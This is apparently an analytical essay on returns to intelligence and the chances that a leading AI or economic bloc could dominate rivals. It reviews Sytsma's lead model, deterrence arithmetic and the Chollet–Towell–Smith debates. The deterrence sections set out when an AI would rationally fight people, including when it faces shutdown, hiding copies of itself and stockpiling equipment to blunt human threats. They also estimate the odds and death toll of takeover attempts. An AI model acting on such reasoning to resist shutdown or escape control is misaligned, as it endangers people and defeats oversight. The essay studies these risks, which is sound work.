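Rivals can stop a leader from dominating them without matching its power. The student dissertation *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (Wu, 2022) argues that they only need enough power to resist, which usually takes less time to build. The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945 but did not gain control of the world. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb four years later and could deter an attack long before it had as many bombs as the Americans.

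Bostrom's answer depends on how quickly AI improves. According to Grace's guide, he finds that leading projects in the past were typically a few months to a few years ahead of the next. A lead of that length changes little if AI improves slowly, but if improvement accelerates sharply, a project that starts just behind the leader may still be far inferior when the leader reaches superintelligence. The leader could then stop it from going further. To win, the leader would only have to keep every other AI below some level of power, not destroy it. In the fast case of the growth example, however, the AI needs 4.6 years to reach even odds, longer than most of the leads Bostrom describes.

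Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, works out when a lead grows and when it fades. The model has two economic blocs whose AI can do any job a person can do. It follows the gap between them in the quality of their AI, x, and in how widely they use it, z. Both gaps are logarithms of the ratio between the blocs. Once any initial head start has ended, and if computer hardware is plentiful, the gaps change as follows:

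dx/dt = λₓx + βz and dz/dt = ρx + λ_z z

λₓ and λ_z are negative if the gaps tend to close by themselves, for example because the follower copies the leader. β is how much wider use improves the technology, and ρ is how much better technology widens its use. When both gaps tend to close by themselves, the lead still grows if

βρ > λₓλ_z

Suppose each gap would shrink by about 20 per cent a year if the other had no effect on it, so λₓλ_z is 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.1, their product is 0.01 and the follower catches up. If both are 0.3, their product is 0.09 and the lead eventually grows by about 10 per cent a year. Because the gaps are logarithms, the difference between the blocs' growth rates also keeps rising, whereas it was constant in the growth example.

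If better AI speeds up its own improvement, so that λₓ is positive, the lead grows whatever the values of β and ρ. A hardware shortage slows that growth but may not protect the follower, because the leader can spend its extra income on more hardware. For example, a leader with a hundred times the follower's income that spent a tenth of its own income on hardware would be spending ten times the follower's entire income.

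Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with randomly chosen parameters. The lead faded in 21 per cent of them, and in 51 per cent the leader's income reached at least 100 times the follower's within 20 years. If the two start with equal incomes, the ratio of the leader's income to the follower's must grow by about 26 per cent a year to reach 100 in that time. The AI in the growth example also needs a hundredfold relative increase, so it would reach even odds in 20 years at that pace.

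These percentages depend on the ranges Sytsma chose for the parameters, so they are not estimates of how likely such dominance is. The ranges are wide because nobody knows the true values. Sytsma drew λₓ evenly from −0.3 to 0.5. Five eighths of that range is positive, so in most runs the technology gap reinforced itself by assumption. Those runs produced 96 per cent of the hundredfold gaps.

The simulations are more informative about what a follower can do. Sytsma reran those that had ended in a hundredfold gap, with the follower restricting the leader's access to advanced chips and its ability to add hardware once the leader's income reached five times the follower's. Restrictions of medium strength prevented the hundredfold gap in about two thirds of the runs where λₓ was negative, but in only 6 per cent of those where it was positive. Even the strongest restrictions prevented it in only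 12 per cent of the runs with positive λₓ. How long a lead lasts may therefore depend heavily on whether AI can improve itself, although the value of a given lead in a conflict does not.

Sytsma's framework covers only economic dominance. It describes two societies that both control their AI and leaves open whether the richer one could dominate the other militarily. That would depend on institutions, deterrence and the choices both sides make.

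### Deterrence and destroying the prize

A win probability does not include what the fighting destroys. Let p be the AI's chance of winning, d the share of the prize that its opponents can destroy first, and s the share it can expect to have if it keeps the peace. If the AI cares only about its average gain, it does better to fight when

p(1 − d) > s

Suppose the AI has a 90 per cent chance of winning, but people can destroy 95 per cent of what it wants before they lose. Fighting would get it 4.5 per cent of what it wants on average. If it can expect 10 per cent by cooperating, it should not fight, even though it would very likely win. Countries with small nuclear arsenals deter much stronger ones in this way. People might similarly threaten the data centres, power stations and chip factories that an AI would need after its victory.

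This protection is weakest when people are about to shut the AI down for good, which is also when they most need it. In that case s is zero, and 4.5 per cent is better than nothing. An AI that wants to survive may also care little about damage to cities, and could reduce d by hiding copies of itself and stocks of equipment. People also depend on the power stations they would be threatening to destroy, so an AI might reasonably doubt that they would do it.

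Attitudes to risk matter too. One reader of Grace's guide, drawing on Bostrom, noted that the United States would probably not have accepted a gamble with a 50 per cent chance of world dominance and a 50 per cent chance of destruction. An AI that valued only the average result might accept it, if it cared enough about what it could do with the world afterwards. Bostrom also expects an AI with a decisive advantage to be more likely to use it than a human organisation would be. We don't know what attitude to risk a future AI will have, and we couldn't find out by measuring its intelligence.

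### When a small chance of success matters

An AI with a 5 per cent chance of taking over the world does not have a decisive strategic advantage, because Bostrom's term requires advantages sufficient for complete domination. But if a successful takeover killed all eight billion people, a 5 per cent chance of it would mean 400 million deaths on average. An AI could therefore lack a decisive advantage and still give people good reason to worry.

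The risk also begins well before the AI reaches even odds. In the growth example with a steepness of 1, the AI has about a 1 per cent chance of winning on the first day and a 7 per cent chance after two years of growth at the fast rate. With a steepness of 3, luck helps the weaker side less, and the chances are one in a million on the first day and 0.04 per cent after two years.

Repeated attempts add to the danger. If separate AI systems made 69 independent attempts, each with a 1 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 50 per cent. Real attempts would not be independent, because people would learn from early failures and copies of one AI would tend to make the same mistakes. But an AI with little to lose might try at odds a government would never accept, so we can't assume attempts will be rare while the chance of success is low.

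Grace reaches a similar position in the counterarguments written for AI Impacts, which list many gaps in the case for catastrophe. Grace still considers the risk a reasonable concern, but does not see how anyone could think catastrophe overwhelmingly likely. The five premises support the same view, because a realistic chance that enough of them hold is sufficient to justify precautions, while predicting that an AI will take over requires all of them to hold, or some other route to power.

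### What economic averages can show

Sceptics often cite AI's modest economic effects so far as evidence that returns to intelligence are low. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* describes GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark of realistic tasks from many occupations. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on GDPval soon after the benchmark's release, but AI's economic effects remained muted, partly because the benchmark does not fully reflect real jobs.

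This evidence bears on premise 3, because an AI that can't turn its abilities into income will grow slowly unless it finds another source of resources. It has little bearing on premise 2. Suppose one country's AI doubles productivity in a sector that makes up 1 per cent of its economy, and does nothing elsewhere. Total output rises by 1 per cent. If that sector is computer security, and a conflict depends on computer security alone, the country has a multiplier of 2 in that conflict. With a steepness of 3, it beats an otherwise equal rival 89 per cent of the time.

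The average return can also be large without giving either country an advantage. If AI doubles output in every sector of both countries, each still has an even chance of winning.

Economic averages are even weaker evidence for judging premise 4, because output statistics don't measure who would win a conflict. The atomic bomb added almost nothing to what American consumers could buy in 1945, and nobody could have judged its military value from the economy's growth rate.

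## Disputes in which the sides measure different things

Some disputes about returns to intelligence persist because the two sides measure different things. Felten and his readers used different scales for playing strength, Miles and titotal asked about different outcomes, and Barak and Edelman compared AI with people who also have AI. To find out what the two sides actually disagree about, we can specify each claim's unit of intelligence, outcome, comparison, part of the curve, and other resources and time.

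Chollet compared intelligence to a ball in posts from March 2026. He argued that intelligence is a "conversion ratio, with an optimality bound", rather than an unbounded quantity like height. He wrote that clever people are not quite at the bound and that machines will also have faster processing, unlimited working memory and perfect recall. But he argued that people can mostly get those advantages from tools.

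Alex Towell, in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, replied that people are near the bound only on the kinds of problem their ancestors faced. The essayist Clifford Sosin doubts the power of intelligence for a different reason. He argues, in Sébastien's summary (*The limit of intelligence is contact with reality*), that reasoning fills the gaps between known facts, so discovery in complex fields has to wait for experiments. Noah Smith thinks AI could bring large gains even if Chollet is right, because we can copy it, and it can collect unwritten know-how and use patterns too complicated for people to grasp.

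Readers of the Bankless podcast's interview with Yudkowsky had a similar dispute. A sceptic argued that tasks have limits that even infinite intelligence can't pass. A critic replied that such limits don't restrict an AI's power over the world.

| | Unit of intelligence | Outcome | Comparison | Part of the curve | Other resources and time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chollet | Efficiency of learning | Skill gained from given knowledge and experience | The best possible learner | From clever people to the limit | People may use tools |
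| Towell | Several abilities, including how many variables a mind can relate at once | Hard problems solved | People with notebooks and computers | Beyond human working memory | Large amounts of data |
| Sosin | Reasoning from known facts | Discoveries in complex fields | The predicted "singularity" | Above the cleverest people | Experiments take as long as before |
| Smith | Human-style reasoning plus a computer's speed and memory | Productivity | An economy without AI | At or just above human level | Data centres, robots and sensors, over years |
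| Bankless sceptic | Computing power | Speed of a program, or victory in a conflict | People with AI tools and more resources | From slightly superhuman to infinite | No new scientific data |
| Bankless critic | Ability relative to people | Power over the world | People | Slightly superhuman and far beyond | The AI can choose its methods |

### Chollet's conversion ratio

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, set out to define intelligence in a way that allows comparisons between two systems and with humans. In simplified form, his measure is

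intelligence = (skill reached × difficulty of generalising) / (prior knowledge + experience)

averaged over a stated range of tasks. Suppose two systems learn to read X-rays equally well, one from 1,000 images and the other from 100,000. If neither knew anything at the start, the first is 100 times as intelligent on this measure. But a hospital that could buy either system would have no reason to prefer it, because they read X-rays equally well. A limit on this ratio is also not a limit on skill, since even a learner at the limit can keep improving as it gains experience.

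Whether people are near the limit is a factual question. As evidence that they are, Towell cites human scores of about 85 per cent on ARC, a set of puzzles that Chollet designed to test learning from a few examples. These scores show that people can solve puzzles that other people wrote for them, but not how many fewer examples a better learner would need.

Artificial tasks would make a better test, because we can calculate the best possible result. If a hidden rule is one of 1,024 equally likely rules, each yes-or-no example can at best halve the possibilities, so no learner can reliably identify the rule from fewer than ten. Chollet is right about that task if people need 11 examples, but if they need 40, the best possible learner is about four times as efficient. The calculation is much harder for real tasks. Solomonoff induction, the theoretical ideal that Towell names, assigns a weight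 to every explanation that a computer could represent, with more weight on simpler ones, and no computer can carry it out exactly.

The answer also depends on how we count what people know from birth. Suppose a person learns a task from 10 examples but was born with knowledge worth another 90, while a machine that starts with nothing needs 50. By Chollet's formula, which counts inborn knowledge, the machine is twice as intelligent, although it needs five times as many examples. Towell describes the measure as how little data a learner needs, which leaves out inborn knowledge and makes people look more intelligent.

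Towell's main objection is the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no learning method is best for every possible problem. The theorem weights all possible problems equally, including those in which the past is no guide to the future, so it does not show that people do badly on the problems they actually meet. But it does mean that "near the optimum" is meaningless until we say which problems count. Chollet's formula already requires a stated range of tasks, so Towell and Chollet do not disagree on this point.

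In *My Childhood Role Model*, Yudkowsky (2008) draws a scale of intelligence on which the distance from the "village idiot" to Einstein is tiny compared with the distance from a chimpanzee to either of them. This scale and the ball could both be right, although they seem to conflict. If the maximum score is 100, and the chimpanzee scores 40, the village idiot 95 and Einstein 96, then people differ very little and are also near the limit. The only conflict is over how far the scale continues above Einstein, and comparing human brains with chimpanzee brains cannot settle that.

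Other writers reject the idea of a scale. Brock (2026), in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, argues that nobody has justified the assumption that intelligence comes in amounts. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* warns that an excellent result on an IQ test doesn't show broad ability, and that failing an apparently obvious task doesn't show a lack of it. If they are right, nobody can draw a single curve of returns to intelligence. That would count equally against Chollet's claim that people are near the top of such a curve and the claim that they are near the bottom. We could still ask whether a particular AI would beat a particular opponent.

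### Where Smith and Chollet disagree

Smith accepts that Chollet may be right about individual minds. He had suggested a year earlier that people might already be close to the theoretical maximum at some kinds of judgement. He expects AI to become better at mathematics than Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, but thinks it may never be much better than a thoughtful person at recommending a film.

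Most of the gains Smith expects do not require greater intelligence in Chollet's sense. If a person needs ten examples to learn a new task and the best possible learner needs nine, the room for improvement is about 11 per cent. But if a company runs 1,000 copies of an AI that learns only as well as the person, it can do 1,000 times as much work with no change in the ratio of skill to experience.

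Smith compares this to discovering a way to manufacture more land in any city. One of his readers objected that machines wear out and each additional one is worth less, so companies eventually stop buying them. Smith agreed and said he expects more machines per person, not infinite output. He therefore disagrees with people who predict explosive growth, but not with Chollet.

Part of the dispute is about what the word "intelligence" covers. According to *Superintelligence is already here, today*, most people a century ago would probably have included memory and fast calculation, and the word's meaning narrowed after computers became better at both. The gains from a computer's speed and memory count as returns to intelligence in the older sense, but as returns to computing equipment in Chollet's sense. Agreeing on one meaning would settle this part of the dispute without changing anyone's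 forecast.

The factual disagreement is about Chollet's claim that people can get most of a machine's other advantages from tools. Smith argues that the world may contain "cloud laws", regularities that are reliable but too diffuse for a person to understand or explain. People could not find them by working together, because each member of a group has to understand a part and describe it to the others. If such laws are common, Smith says, Chollet is wrong to think that people with older computing tools can approach AI's ability in science.

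Towell argues similarly that a notebook can store 500 variables, but its owner can think about only seven or so at once and may miss a pattern that involves all of them. This can happen, but storage and ordinary tools are sometimes enough to find such a pattern. For example, suppose a panel has 500 switches and a light that is on whenever an odd number of them are up. If the switches move at random, someone who studies any seven of them will find no connection with the light, but anyone who thinks of counting the raised switches can find the rule with a pencil. People cannot find a pattern that involves many variables only if it has no short description that a person could think of.

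Protein folding may be such a case. Towell cites AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. It learned from roughly 170,000 structures that laboratories had already worked out, so its success is not evidence of efficient learning and does not contradict Chollet's claim about the ball. But it does count against his claim about tools, because scientists with supercomputers had tried for decades to solve the same problem.

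Chollet could reply that AlphaFold is a tool that people use. If tools include AI, his claim is much easier to defend, but it becomes a claim about people with AI and depends on whether they can trust its output. Towell points out that a laboratory can check a predicted protein structure by experiment, while people may be unable to check the reasoning of a more general system. If tools exclude AI, we can test the claim by giving the same data to an AI and to experts with older software, then comparing their predictions for new cases. CASP, a regular contest in predicting protein structures, comes close to this test, and AlphaFold won it by a wide margin in 2020. Similar contests in economics or materials science would show whether proteins are unusual.

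### Contact with reality

According to Sosin, reasoning alone can solve problems in fields such as law, coding and mathematics, but in complex fields such as biology and economics, more intelligence does not remove the need to build prototypes or wait for clinical trials.

Sosin's forecast is close to Smith's, although it sounds much more pessimistic. Sébastien reports that Sosin expects AI to have an impact on the scale of the industrial revolution, and Smith calls the spread of AI and robots "basically another industrial revolution". Sosin describes AI as incremental because he is comparing it with predictions of warp drives and minds beyond our understanding, while Smith describes the possible gains as huge because he is comparing them with ordinary productivity growth.

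They also agree that AI needs new facts. Smith's example is refining rare earths, metals that are difficult to separate from one another. Chinese refiners have spent four decades learning small tricks for doing it cheaply. American refiners could record their workers with smart glasses and sensors, let an AI suggest changes, and test its suggestions. Suppose engineers at a plant can test one change a week. If one in 20 of their own ideas works, they make two or three improvements a year. If one in five of the AI's ideas works, they make about ten from the same number of tests. Sosin's limit still applies to the number of tests, but not to how much the engineers learn from each.

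A reader doubted that recordings would be enough, because they show what workers do but not why. Refiners could check this by comparing how fast costs fall at plants with and without such a system, when both run the same number of tests.

The remaining disagreement is about how much of the world follows cloud laws. Smith's best example is language. Researchers spent decades looking for simple rules behind it and made little progress, but AI now writes fluently without anyone having found them. This shows that at least one complex system is regular enough for AI to imitate. However, AI learned from an enormous amount of existing text, and no comparable record exists of how economies or living cells respond to changes.

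To test Smith's idea in a given field, researchers could train models on more and more data and measure their errors on new cases. If the errors keep falling, the field has regularities that people have missed. If they stop falling, the data may be too poor, or the models may have reached what Narayanan and Kapoor call irreducible error. The models should be compared with simple methods as well as human experts, since engineers already control many systems they don't fully understand by measuring errors and correcting them quickly, as a thermostat does.

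### Usefulness and self-improvement

An older exchange about Chollet's views mixes the question of what intelligence can achieve with the question of whether AI can make itself more intelligent. Yudkowsky answered Chollet's 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion" in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* quotes Chollet's own summary that our environment, not our brain, is the bottleneck, and that most human intelligence is in our civilisation and tools.

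*Will AIs Exceed Human Intelligence?* (2026) objects that the limits Chollet places on the usefulness of software are "only an argument about utility, not whether it can happen". This is a fair reply to someone who denies that AI can become more intelligent, but questions of power depend on usefulness.

The two also make different comparisons. Chollet wrote that no human has ever designed anything smarter than themselves. *Will AIs Exceed Human Intelligence?* answers that Anthropic's Claude Opus outdoes its designers at many things, and explains that a team built something better than any one member. The standard could be a single designer, a team or a whole civilisation, and the AI could exceed one of these while falling short of another.

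Smith has since become sceptical that discussions of AI safety should centre on self-improvement (*Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, 2026). Measuring how much AI speeds up AI research would provide evidence about whether an explosion is coming. Testing Chollet's claim about usefulness would instead require measuring how much more organisations achieve when only their AI improves.

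### The Bankless comments

The sceptic's main example was an AI that tries to speed up a computer program. With ordinary computing power, the AI might make the program 10 per cent faster than the best human programmers could, and with infinite computing power, 11 per cent faster. The sceptic invented these numbers, but said that 1,000 and 1,010 per cent would make the same point.

We can calculate such a limit for sorting a list. A list of n items can be in n! different orders, and comparing two items can at best halve the number of orders still possible. Any method that relies on comparisons therefore needs at least log₂(n!) of them in the worst case, which is about 18.49 million for a list of a million items. Merge sort, which von Neumann devised in 1945, never needs more than about 18.95 million, so no programmer, however intelligent, could reduce that maximum by more than about 2.4 per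 cent with another comparison method.

But the limit applies only to methods that compare items. If the items are whole numbers below a million, a program can put each one in the slot with its number and then read the slots in order, without comparing any two items. The program still has to read the whole list, so a different limit applies.

The critic accepted that individual tasks have limits. A being as far above us as we are above insects might make a sorting algorithm only 90 per cent faster, and even a god could not make 2 + 2 equal 3, but such a god "could still split the world like a pea". The two sides therefore agree about sorting, but the sceptic was describing the absolute payoff from one task and the critic power over opponents.

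If an 11 per cent limit applied to everything an AI did, however, the sceptic would be right about power too. The AI's multiplier would be 1.11, so in a contest with a steepness of 3 it would beat an opponent with equal resources 58 per cent of the time, and an opponent with twice its resources only 15 per cent of the time. The factual question is whether limits this tight apply to the activities that decide conflicts, including the invention of new methods.

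Another online writer made a related argument that returns to better prediction diminish sharply, measuring them by the profit on an insurance policy. The policy pays $1 million if a disaster happens, and the client will pay at most $100,000 for it. At that price, an insurer who is only 90 per cent sure the client is safe expects no profit. The expected profit is $90,000 at 99 per cent and $99,000 at 99.9 per cent, and it can never exceed $100,000. The improvement from 99 to 99.9 per cent matters more if the outcome is which insurer wins the client. Suppose two insurers compete for a client whose true risk is 0.1 per cent. The one who knows this can offer the policy for $9,000, while a rival who believes the risk is 1 per cent needs at least $10,000. The better forecaster can win every such client, although that improvement added only a tenth as much profit as the improvement from 90 to 99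 per cent.

The critic's historical example was the atomic bomb. Someone in the 1920s could have argued that explosives had diminishing returns, so even a huge research programme would produce bombs only a few times as powerful as existing ones. That would have been a reasonable forecast for chemical explosives, but splitting every atom in a kilogram of uranium-235 releases about as much energy as 17,000 tonnes of TNT.

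The sceptic also argued that major inventions need a minimum amount of new data and equipment. On this view, even infinite computing power could not design molecular machines from current knowledge, because many possible laws of physics fit the existing observations. The history of the atomic bomb supports both sides. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered fission in 1938 with equipment that fitted on a table, but the Manhattan Project needed huge factories to turn the discovery into a weapon. To judge how often an AI could avoid such requirements, we would need to know how many experiments and how much equipment past breakthroughs required, and what share better reasoning could have made unnecessary.

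The critic then stopped assuming exotic technology and argued that an AI only slightly better than people at politics and engineering would be dangerous enough. The sceptic relied on people having more resources and AI tools of their own, and compared these to the extra stones a weaker player gets in Go. The sceptic guessed that the best programs were about nine stones stronger than an average player, and that perfect play might be worth 11. This is a claim about how large an advantage in resources would offset greater intelligence, not about who would win on equal terms.

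They also disagreed about how long AI would stay near the human level. The sceptic expected gains to grow only as the logarithm of computing power. The critic answered that Go programs had similar returns but passed through the human range quickly. In the interview, Yudkowsky had recalled, without being sure of the details, that one of DeepMind's programs spent about 30 minutes of its training at a human level.

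A logarithmic curve is compatible with both expectations. Suppose a program reaches beginner level after one minute of training, and each doubling of its training time adds one stone. It will be nine stones stronger after eight and a half hours, but gaining another nine will take about six months. If the best humans are nine stones above a beginner, the program passes them on the first day and then improves very slowly.

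Handicap contests in more realistic settings would help settle the rest of the dispute. For example, researchers could have an AI run a simulated company against human teams that had more money and their own AI tools, and measure how large an advantage the humans needed to do equally well. If that advantage stopped growing as AI improved, the sceptic's view would gain support, at least for running companies. If it kept growing, limits on individual tasks would be a poor reason to expect limits on power.
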